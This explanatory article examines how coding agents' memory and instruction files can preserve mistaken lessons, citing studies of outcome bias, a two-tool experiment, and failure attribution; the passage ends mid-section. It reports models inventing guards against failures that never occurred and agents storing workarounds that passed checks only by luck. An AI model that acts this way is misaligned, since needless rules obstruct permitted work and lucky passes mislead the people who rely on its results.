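# How coding agents' memory and rule files can preserve wrong lessons from failures

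## How coding agents carry notes from one session to the next

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so developers and the agents themselves write notes for later runs to load. The notes cover things like how to build the project, which commands to avoid, and what went wrong before and why. Some of them are lessons, which are rules or advice inferred from how earlier runs went. A correct lesson can save hours of repeated work, but if the writer misunderstood a failure, every later run that loads the lesson starts with the same misunderstanding.

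### Why a session starts blank

A session is one continuous run of an agent. The model inside it works only from the text in the current request and keeps nothing afterwards. Cursor's *Rules*, a documentation page for the Cursor code editor, gives this as the reason for having rule files. The model can appear to remember earlier steps in a session because of the harness, the software around it that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and guards. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows how this works in a small research agent named Ark. After every step, Ark adds the tool it ran, the arguments and the output to a list, and it builds the next request to the model from that list. The list exists only in the computer's working memory, so it disappears when the program ends, and the next run starts with an empty one.

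Commercial agents keep more of each session. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool call and result to a log file on the developer's machine, so the developer can resume an old session. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an ordinary new session starts with a fresh context window (the text that the model can take in at one time) and none of the earlier conversation. If the window fills up during a long session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can leave out detailed instructions from early on.

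*Repository memory*, a set of slides from a 2026 UT Austin computer science course, gives a small example of the consequences. On a Monday, a developer told an agent that Windows students could not run one of the course's build commands. The agent proposed a line that uses git, the version-control program, to find the project's folder. That line was itself the bug, because git on those machines prints the path in a form that Windows Python cannot use. Fixing this took forty minutes, one wrong repair and one revert. On Wednesday, in a new session on the same project, the agent wrote the same line again.

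### What carries over

A coding agent can use what it learned in an earlier session only if something outside the model stores it. The simplest option is an instruction file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an agent loads as standing guidance for a project. *Memorix* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness finds these files before the agent's first step and inserts them in full into the model's context, including any style rules, working conventions and safety limits.

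Many agents also write their own notes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, found five agents with no lasting memory, among them SWE-agent and OpenHands, which treat each task as independent. Five others, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, keep some information between sessions. These are tools for interactive work, where it is useful to remember a project's conventions and past decisions. They differ in who approves a note. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, reports that Codex merges new memories automatically, while Gemini CLI extracts proposed changes from finished sessions and holds them in an inbox until the user has reviewed them. No other system in the study had such an inbox, so in most of them a lesson can take effect before anyone has read it.

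Other memory stores are searchable archives. *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own* (Corvoysier, 2026) presents funes, a tool that indexes the session logs already on a developer's machine. An agent can then look up, for example, why the project stopped using a certain parser. Such an archive can hold far more than an agent could load at once, but it helps only if the search returns the right passage.

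Teams can also save postmortems in the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history. A postmortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes meant to prevent another. The Texas course uses two files for this. AGENTS.md, which every session loads, has a short rule against passing that git command's output to Python, with what to do instead and what breaks otherwise. HISTORY.md, which no session loads automatically, has a dated entry that gives the reasoning and explains that the obvious repair brings the bug back. The course separates the two because a line in AGENTS.md takes up room in every future session, while a line in HISTORY.md takes up none until someone searches for it.

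### Claude Code's memory files

Claude Code has both an instruction file and notes that the agent writes, so it is a convenient system to examine in detail. The table draws on Anthropic's page *How Claude remembers your project* and on the page's November 2026 version.

| | CLAUDE.md | MEMORY.md and its topic files |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer or team | The agent |
| Where it lives | The project's main folder or its `.claude` folder, usually under version control; personal and organisation-wide versions live elsewhere | A memory folder for each project under `~/.claude/projects/`, on one machine |
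| What loads at the start | The whole file, up to 4 MiB | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first |
| What loads later | CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, when the agent works there | Topic files, when the agent opens them |

Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because models follow long files less reliably. MEMORY.md is an index to more detailed topic files, and only its first 200 lines reach the model at the start of the next session. When a new entry pushes the index over this limit, Claude Code saves the entry anyway and returns an error message with an instruction for the model to shorten the file.

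Authorship is also more mixed in practice than the table shows. The `/init` command has the agent draft a CLAUDE.md from the code, and a developer can ask the agent to add a rule to an existing one, so a line in the team's own file may be an agent's inference. Anthropic suggests that developers add to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, and Cursor suggests updating a rule when the agent gets something wrong.

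Anthropic sets a narrower scope for the notes the agent writes itself. They cover the user's role and preferences, corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing project work, and pointers to outside information. Under the documented rules, the agent should skip debugging fixes and anything it could work out from the code. This should keep out many hasty diagnoses. But the agent can still save a mistaken correction from the user or a lesson the user explicitly asks it to remember, and the model itself judges what is worth saving.

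Notes can also outlast the evidence for them. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's folders, the program by default deletes session transcripts after 30 days, except for some that belong to its desktop app. The guide also says that memory files stay until the developer or the agent edits or deletes them. Each transcript is a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations in one run. After a month, a note may still have the date the agent wrote it, but often there is no trajectory left to check it against. This is one route to entrenchment, in which a lesson keeps guiding work after the evidence for it is lost or contradicted.

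Nothing forces the agent to follow these files. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually tries to follow a rule it reads, but no program checks that it has, and if two rules conflict it may pick either one. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends permission settings, which block given commands or files, and hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs at fixed moments whatever the model does. An agent can in principle ignore a mistaken line in CLAUDE.md when the code plainly contradicts it, but a hook based on the same mistake will still run.

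Codex has the same basic division with different settings. At the start of each run, it joins the AGENTS.md files it finds between the project's top folder and the current one, with the most local guidance last. It stops adding files at a combined 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Once a conversation has been idle for a while, a background process turns it into local memory files. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, these files include supporting evidence from earlier conversations, so a later reader has at least something to check. OpenAI launched the feature switched off by default and advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md. GitHub Copilot goes further by backing stored facts about a project with citations to the code and deleting facts that go unused for 28 days, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents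 in VS Code*.

### From a failure to a later action

In every product, a lesson goes through the same steps, and errors can enter at each one. After a failure, an agent or a developer explains what went wrong and writes a note. A new session loads the note, the agent acts on it, and the action leaves a new record that someone may use to write more notes.

A wrong lesson can start before anyone tries to explain a failure, because the code may be correct even though a test failed. A test can fail by chance, or reject correct code because the test itself is wrong. *MemTrace* (2026), which sorts the errors of memory systems by where they arise, sets aside two types that have nothing to do with memory: a faulty reference answer, and an automatic judge that marks an acceptable answer as wrong. A coding agent relies on a verifier (a test or program that checks whether a task was done correctly),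 and a faulty verifier can report failures that never happened.

The next step is explanation, where the usual danger is a misattributed cause, a factor blamed for an outcome it did not produce. A trajectory records the agent's actions in order. If the agent changed three things before the error went away, the trajectory alone does not show which change fixed it, or whether any of them did.

An agent shortens information when it writes a note, and can easily lose qualifications. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, illustrates this with a user's deadly peanut allergy that a summary reduces to "allergic to peanuts". A note can also be too general. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reproduces a memory from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, another fire source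 or an oven. This is reasonable advice for boiling water but not for freezing it. Later updates can also damage a note that was accurate when the agent first saved it.

The harness may fail to load a relevant note because the note is past a size limit or a search fails to find it. A search can also return an irrelevant note whose wording resembles the current task. Instruction files avoid these search errors because the harness loads all the ones that apply to the folder, but it then also loads any overbroad rule in them into every session there, even when the rule is irrelevant.

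Then the agent acts, and it may ignore a sound note or follow an unsound one. It is hard to tell which happened, because an agent with notes can also fail for unrelated reasons. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares failed and successful runs on tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. A judge finds the first departure from a successful run that leads to the failure, then chooses one of five verdicts on its cause, including that no item in memory explains it.

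The record an agent leaves after a session can make a bad lesson look better supported than it is. If an agent follows a needless rule and finishes its task, a later reader may take the success as evidence for the rule. An experiment in *MemDoctor* (2026) gives some idea of how hard such errors are to find afterwards. *MemDoctor* planted errors in the memory of a model that answers questions about long dialogues with images. Distorted records raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model had to diagnose these cases without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of them. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the step that produced the answer, because the cited record appeared to support the answer. The experiment used conversations and deliberate errors, whereas a coding agent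 can often check a note by running the code, though it has little reason to do so when the note already seems to answer the question.

### Three faults that look alike

A note can go wrong in three ways that need different repairs. In an invented example, two tests in an online shop's code write an invoice to the same temporary file. When the test suite runs many tests at once, these two sometimes overwrite each other's invoices and fail.

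Suppose an agent runs into this failure, installs an older version of the PDF library, runs the suite again and sees it pass. It writes: "The new PDF library breaks the invoice tests. Stay on the old version." But the library didn't cause the failure, and the second run passed by luck. Because of the note, the shop now stays on ageing software while the tests still fail from time to time.

A more careful agent finds the shared file and writes: "Invoice tests clash over a temporary file. Always run every test in this project one at a time." The agent has identified the cause correctly, but the lesson's scope, the set of situations in which it is meant to apply, is too wide. The rule covers two thousand tests when only two needed it, so test runs are slow in every later session.

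Now suppose the agent wrote only: "The two invoice tests share a temporary file. Run those two separately." The note is correct in March. In May a developer gives each test its own file but doesn't update the note, so agents keep running the tests separately when they no longer need to.

The PDF note and the one-at-a-time rule are distorted lessons, which name the wrong cause or apply a sound finding too widely. The March note was accurate when written but became outdated when the code changed. An agent in a new session, though, sees all three as short, confidently worded instructions in the same file, and tests will usually pass whichever one it follows.

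A different check exposes each wrong note. Running the suite repeatedly with both versions of the library would show that the library is not at fault. Running the other tests together would show that they do not clash. Only the current test code shows that the reason for the out-of-date note is gone, because the original trajectory and a perfect memory of March would both confirm the note. UT Austin therefore teaches students to delete or correct a note in the same code change that makes it untrue.

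## A lesson written after a chance failure

A sound decision can turn out badly by chance. The more reliable of two deployment tools will still fail occasionally, and a single failure is little reason to switch. But an agent that writes notes after failures may conclude "use the other tool next time" and save that lesson for every later session. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether this happens when a later session also has the evidence against switching.

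### Outcome bias in people

People often judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students saw this case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one.

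The doctor knew the same things in both versions, but the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The original result came from only twenty students, but it has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't also rated the decision higher after a success. The bias can also change what people do next.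 According to *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, professional basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to show anything about how well the team plays.

Outcomes do sometimes carry information. In Baron and Hershey's example, each card you draw from a deck teaches you something if you don't know how many of the cards are red, but nothing if you know it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back. They gave the students the odds in advance so that the outcomes would teach them nothing new, and also to prevent hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it.

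### ReasoningBank's two writing instructions

Nakayashiki's experiment uses the note-writing instructions from *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory system developed largely at Google. After each task, a model reads the record of the run and judges whether it succeeded, without access to the correct answer. If it judges the run a success, it must explain why the run worked and summarise the strategy in its notes. If it judges the run a failure, it must reflect on why the run failed and then write lessons or strategies to prevent a repeat. Each run yields at most three notes. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its notes to the agent's instructions.

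Learning from failures can improve an agent's performance. Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. The agent solved 39.0% of them with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. With the same model, the full system also raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 34.2% to 38.8%.

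The failure instruction presupposes a fault in the run. If a good choice failed by chance, there is no fault to find, and the instruction has no explicit option for reporting this. The judge labeled only 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly, and any success it mistook for a failure also went to the failure instruction. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of between 70% and 90% accuracy and found that the agent did about equally well with all of them, but an average over 187 tasks can easily hide a few lessons that made things worse.

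### The two-tool experiment

Nakayashiki built 256 artificial scenarios, or "worlds". Each has a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that can do it. The tools cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log gives each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%.

Every world starts with a scripted earlier run. In one script, the agent reads the log and picks the better tool because it is more reliable. In the other, it picks the worse tool and gives no reason. Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes, so each choice succeeds in one version and fails in another with a temporary error, such as a message that a server is unavailable.

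One such failure should barely matter. Suppose the better tool has worked in 209 of 240 runs, or 87.1%. Its 32nd failure lowers that rate to 86.7%. If the other tool has worked in 145 of 240 runs, or 60.4%, the better tool would have to fail 106 times in a row before its overall success rate fell below that. An agent that switches after this failure roughly triples the chance that its next run fails, from 13% to 40%. Nakayashiki also screened the worlds so that the better tool's estimated success rate stays at least 10 percentage points ahead even after it fails once more and the other tool succeeds once more.

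A model then reads the scripted run and writes a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instruction for that outcome. Nakayashiki took the wording from the system's released code and changed it slightly, for example to let the model name the tools. A fresh session of the same model then plays an operations agent about to repeat the task. It sees the full log, marked as authoritative, along with the result of the previous run and one memory item, and must name the tool it would call first.

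The memory item could be one of several things:

- the lesson that the model wrote from the run the reader has just heard about;
- the lesson it wrote from the same choice with the opposite outcome;
- a true but irrelevant fact about the task;
- a bare order to use the worse tool on every run.

Two modified writing instructions, discussed below, added four conditions. Nakayashiki published the full plan before collecting the data, then gathered 90,084 valid answers from eleven models on 9 October 2026.

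This test is lenient on the reader, because everything the lesson reports about the tools is also in the log and the previous result. A reader who knew the lesson's origin would have no reason to let it change the choice. But the readers knew only that their notes came from earlier runs of the task, so they might have assumed that a note was based on more experience than it was.

### What the lesson changed

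The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one, averaged over the eleven models.

| Memory item | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from a failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bare order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

After a chance failure, readers given the failure lesson picked the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% for readers given an irrelevant fact.

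A failure might put some readers off a tool even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki's main measure subtracts that effect. With the lesson that matches the previous outcome, the rate was 11.6% after a failure and 0.1% after a success, a difference of 11.5 points. With the irrelevant fact, the rates were 0.4% and 0.1%, a difference of 0.3 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 11.2 points, which Nakayashiki reports as +0.112 (95% interval +0.097 to +0.126). This number would be zero if lessons had no influence on how readers respond to luck.

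The lesson had this effect only when combined with a fresh failure. When readers saw the same failure lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The lesson's advice may have persuaded the readers, or the lesson may have worked simply as a second mention of the failure. Nakayashiki's experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not include a note that recorded the failure as a plain fact, without advice.

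### Room for doubt

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was +0.042 in those worlds and +0.181 in the others.

The gap affects how to read the headline result. Without the statement that failures are unrelated, a reader might reasonably suspect that the last error points to a fault that is still there. Switching tools then goes against the long-run odds, but it is plainly wrong only when the statement is present, so only the smaller figure is a clean measure of error. The two figures come from different worlds, so the gap doesn't prove that the statement itself made the difference. Coding agents will mostly work without such a statement, since build logs rarely come with a guarantee that failures are unrelated. But real failures are also more likely than Nakayashiki's to point to an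 underlying fault.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. When the worse tool happened to work, readers given the resulting lesson chose that tool in 0.4% of runs, compared with 0.3% for readers given the irrelevant fact. The main measure was +0.002, and the data rule out an average effect as large as 0.10, though there could still be a small one. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

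This is more lopsided than ordinary outcome bias, which would make lucky choices look good as well as unlucky ones look bad. Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions may be responsible. The instruction for failures is to explain what went wrong and give "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which encourages a change of approach. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log gives strong evidence against using the worse tool again. The experiment did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the scripted agent gives a reason only when it picks the better tool, so the two kinds of run differ in more than the quality of the choice.

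### Sound advice in the wrong place

One of the example lessons comes from Qwen 3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In that world the task was a backup. The better tool had worked in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196, and the log included the statement about independent failures. The better tool then failed once. The gist of the model's lesson was:

> If one backup tool fails, treat the problem as specific to that tool. Try the other one straight away, in the same run. Don't finish until a backup has succeeded or there is nothing left to try.

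This is good advice for an agent in the middle of a failed backup, but the agent that read it was starting a new run in which nothing had failed. It still chose the worse tool, reasoning that the better one had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back. With the irrelevant fact in memory instead, the same model chose the better tool and cited the two success rates.

The model had correctly limited the lesson to "the same run", but the reader dropped that limit. A lesson from xAI's Grok 4.7, by contrast, was already wrong when the model wrote it. After a chance failure of a build tool, the model warned against choosing tools by their long-run averages and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". A reader who believed that would ignore the best evidence in the log. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each kind of error occurred and picked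 the examples by fixed rules, so it is unclear how typical they are.

### Differences between models

The effect varied widely across the eleven models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the conditions used to calculate the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had small positive effects. The other six had clear positive effects, ranging from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek V4 Pro's was +0.277. With the failure lesson, Qwen's reader chose the worse tool in 39% of worlds.

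Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures don't show whether a model did well because it wrote better lessons or because it read them more critically. Some of the lessons were good. In one world, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised future runs to keep using the tool with the better record.

Harmful lessons are also hard to identify by their wording. Two thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's failure lessons named the worse tool, but none of those lessons led a reader to choose it. Readers of Grok's failure lessons chose the worse tool in 10.5% of worlds, even though none of the lessons named it. A team that searched its agents' notes for recommendations of the wrong tool would have missed all of Grok's harmful lessons.

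A model that resists bare orders may still follow a lesson it wrote after a chance failure. Kimi K3 ignored the order to use the worse tool in all 1,024 of its answers, and Grok 4.7 did so in all but four, yet both followed such lessons. Lessons may be more persuasive because they include a reason, though Nakayashiki makes no claim about the mechanism.

### Two changes to the writing instruction

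Nakayashiki tried two ways of getting better lessons from the same runs. The first kept ReasoningBank's separate instructions and added a three-sentence note. Under the note, the writer should first judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew before the outcome, keeping in mind that one outcome doesn't settle this. The writer may recommend acting differently only if the decision was unsound. Adding the note lowered the worse-tool rate after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

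The second change replaced the two instructions with a single neutral one for both successes and failures. It also invited the writer to say if nothing about the task needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Because the neutral wording and the option to change nothing were introduced together, it is impossible to tell which lowered the rate more.

Under the plan, a change counted as a success only if both the main measure and the simpler gap between the lesson and the irrelevant fact fell, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Both changes passed on the average of all eleven models, but each failed for at least one of the six models with clear effects. With the irrelevant fact in memory, only Qwen 3.8 Max among those six ever chose the worse tool after a chance failure, in 4.3% of worlds. The table shows how often the six models chose it with lessons written under each version of the instructions.

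| Model | Original instructions | Single instruction | With the added note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

The added note met the standard for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The single instruction met it for every model except Mistral Large 4, which neither change helped. A developer would therefore have to test a new instruction on the model that will use it.

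The evidence for both changes has a more serious gap. Every failure in the experiment was a passing error, not a sign that a tool had become less reliable. Real tools sometimes break, and an agent that has learned to disregard failures might keep calling one that no longer works. Nakayashiki did not test for this, and until someone does, it is hard to say how much useful learning agents would lose at the lower rates.

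### From one lesson to a working memory

The experiment covers only one step in a longer process. A model wrote one lesson, a reader saw it once, and the reader had to choose between two tools without running either. In a real memory store, a bad lesson might get lost among hundreds of others, or it might gain support each time an agent acts on it. The experiment also didn't measure how often coding agents face such a choice. Most agents don't have a tidy log of 240 past runs to check a lesson against, which could make them easier to mislead than Nakayashiki's readers.

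Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found that chance affected what an agent stored in a memory that built up over time. They reran ReasoningBank on WebArena with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Some tasks require the distance or travel time between two places, which the agent should look up on a map website. The site sometimes failed to load, so the agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and doesn't account for roads. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass. The agent saved this workaround as a strategy and retrieved it more and more often in later tasks.

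Whether the formula was saved to memory varied from run to run, and the agent used it more when it was saved earlier. This may be one reason why identical runs scored differently. The best and worst of three runs on the map tasks were 2.8 percentage points apart without memory and 8.3 points apart with ReasoningBank. Across all of WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the score by an average of 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual task order, a gain small enough to be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks.

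The haversine lesson came from lucky successes, which had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's worlds. The results probably differed because Nakayashiki's readers could see from the log that the worse tool usually failed, whereas the map agent had no record of how often its formula gave a wrong answer. Better labels would not have solved the problem. Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the benchmark's own verdict on each task instead of a model's guess, and by that verdict the lucky estimates had passed. Bugs in the benchmark's checking code also marked some correct answers as failures, and the agent then wrote lessons about mistakes it had not made.

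## Rules against failures that never happened, and other misplaced causes

A model can report a failure even when every run it reads went well and the checker worked perfectly. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small test of this. It studies systems in which a model reads records of past runs and adds guards to the harness. These guards are pieces of code that block or repair certain actions, and like Claude Code's hooks, they take effect even if the agent would have acted differently.

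### A board game with nothing to fix

The test uses records of a simple game on a four-by-four board. A tag marks each move as legal or illegal. The three possible violations are a badly written move, a move off the board, and an illegal attempt at castling, the chess move that shifts king and rook together. The move generator cannot produce castling, so that violation occurs only where Wang and colleagues insert it by hand. A short program checks for violations by reading the relevant field of each record, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

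A model reads a batch of games, switches on any of four guards or none, and gives a one-sentence reason. One guard repairs badly written moves, one blocks moves off the board, and one only adds comments. The fourth, the castling guard, blocks any "special-rule violation", although the menu of guards never mentions castling. Five models each saw three kinds of evidence 12 times.

| Evidence | What the games contained | Runs that switched on the castling guard |
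|---|---|---|
| Real violation | Four illegal castling moves, tagged as illegal | 60 of 60 |
| Featureless | Only legal moves, with no square repeated | 0 of 60 |
| Harmless pattern | Only legal moves, with a square repeated by coincidence in three to five of 12 games | 15 of 60 |

The models could clearly use the guard correctly. They also chose it in 60 of 60 runs when Wang and colleagues removed every verbal hint linking the illegal move to the guard. But they switched it on for no valid reason in a quarter of the runs with the harmless pattern. One model objected to "repeated moves to the same position", though the tags marked all of those moves as legal.

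Z.ai's GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false alarms. Qwen3.7 Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro one, and the other two models none. Wang and colleagues later tested three more models, and only the weakest of them invented a failure, in 2 of 12 runs. The rate of 15 in 60 is therefore a poor guide to how often models in general invent failures. The evidence also comes from a single game. A variant about security rules at first seemed to show needless fixes at rates of up to 98%, but the effect disappeared once Wang and colleagues corrected flaws in the set-up.

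### Three conditions that had to coincide

Wang and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and found that the false alarms depended on three conditions:

- **The pattern resembled a familiar rule.** Chess has a rule about repeated positions, and many board games forbid moving to an occupied square. When Wang and colleagues planted a repeated square in four of 12 games, models switched on the guard in 13 of 60 runs. With three patterns that match no well-known rule, such as moves that share a column, they did so in 0 of 180.
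- **The list of rules might have been incomplete.** Adding one sentence, which stated that the tags were authoritative and the rules complete, reduced the false alarms from 15 to 0 in 60.
- **The instruction took failures for granted.** The original wording told the model that it was looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures. A neutral wording, which asked for whatever guards the records warranted, also gave 0 in 60.

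With any one condition removed, no false alarms occurred in 60 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Wang and colleagues argue that systems for improving harnesses usually work under all three conditions. A coding agent that has to explain what went wrong often does too. The request implies a fault, nobody has listed all of the project's rules, and the model has learned many conventions from other projects.

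### Why the useless guard stays

The castling guard is hard to get rid of because it does nothing in legal games. Suppose a system scores its guards by the share of games without a violation. If all 12 games are legal, the score is 12 out of 12 with or without the guard, so the system has no score-based reason to delete it.

Wang and colleagues simulated a system that let a model add guards in each round but not remove them, and that accepted any addition that didn't lower the score. The castling guard was present in 1 of 60 simulations after the first round, then in 8, 10 and finally 11. The instruction was neutral and the prompt showed the perfect score, so models in a repeated process can add the guard without being told that something failed. Wang and colleagues think being given the job of adding guards was enough pressure for some models. In the one-off tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash had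 switched on the guard only when there was a real violation, but here it did so without one in 5 of its 12 simulations.

The guard is permanent because removals are banned, so we can't infer much from its permanence about systems that allow them. When Wang and colleagues let models reconsider their guards, with no new information, the models removed the useless one 88% of the time.

A stricter system, which accepted only additions that raised the score, still accepted the guard twice because the model had proposed it together with real repairs. Wang and colleagues excluded it completely by requiring each new guard to come with a game in which the checker confirmed a violation that the guard would fix. All 60 simulations with this requirement still adopted the real repairs. Few software projects have such a perfect checker, but a team can at least ask which recorded failure a proposed rule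 would have prevented.

### Finding the cause of a real failure

Most lessons are about failures that did happen, but whose causes are hard to find. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and usually test it by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from multi-agent systems. The correct answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best approach at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%.

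Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on part of the same benchmark. The models found the exact step in 43–52% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25–39% of the long ones, which average 29. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 long logs, too few to rank the models.

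Coding agents often produce much longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Some come from SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, which test software repair and command-line work. The runs typically continued for 48 steps after the decisive error. When DeepSeek V4 Flash read a whole log at once, it found the exact step where the error occurred in 7.6% of runs. When the same model summarised parts of the log and then returned to the original text, it found the step in 24.1% of all runs and 38.3% of those from SWE-bench Pro. A stronger model might do better, but a lesson based on one reading of a long log will still often blame the wrong step.

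People also disagree about such logs. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators reading the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements, but some of the models' "wrong" answers may still be reasonable readings. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the models' poor results largely to benchmarks that allow only one cause per failure. A benchmark can also be too easy. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step gives the expected answer 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

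### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid arguments about which step caused a failure by introducing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed the opening of successful runs exactly, introduced one error into each and let them continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 1,251 of the text-based runs.

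| Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole log at once | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 91.4% |

Random guessing does so well because the runs are short. ReCast is a small network that scores each step from a language model's internal activity. Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On the original Who&When, where nobody planted the errors, a version trained on different data found the exact step in 45.4% of the short logs and 33.3% of the long ones.

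Planted errors may be easier to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. In the two agent systems whose logs record the agent's reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the planted errors. One of those errors was a claim that a book was ready to be placed, though an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. You can't know that the claim is false without reading the earlier step, so the classifier must have picked up on the wording. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole log, scored only 56–59% on the same system.

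That system's logs also contain no reasoning after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained small models on these logs until they found at least 99.7% of the errors. When the gaps were then filled with plausible reasoning, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Xu and Gao did not examine ReCast, so it is unclear how much of its 91.4% comes from similar clues.

### Causes in cloud incident reports

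Postmortems of real outages are closer to what a software team would give an agent. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A model reads what engineers knew when they first reported an incident, then proposes a root cause and a way to limit the damage. The providers wrote the reports after solving the problem, so Tran and colleagues had to remove sentences that gave the answer away. They also excluded three other providers because most of those providers' reports gave too little detail about causes or remedies.

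The benchmark counts the provider's published explanation as correct, so a model scores well by agreeing with the engineers. Nobody checks whether removing the stated cause would have prevented the outage.

### Changing one step and running again

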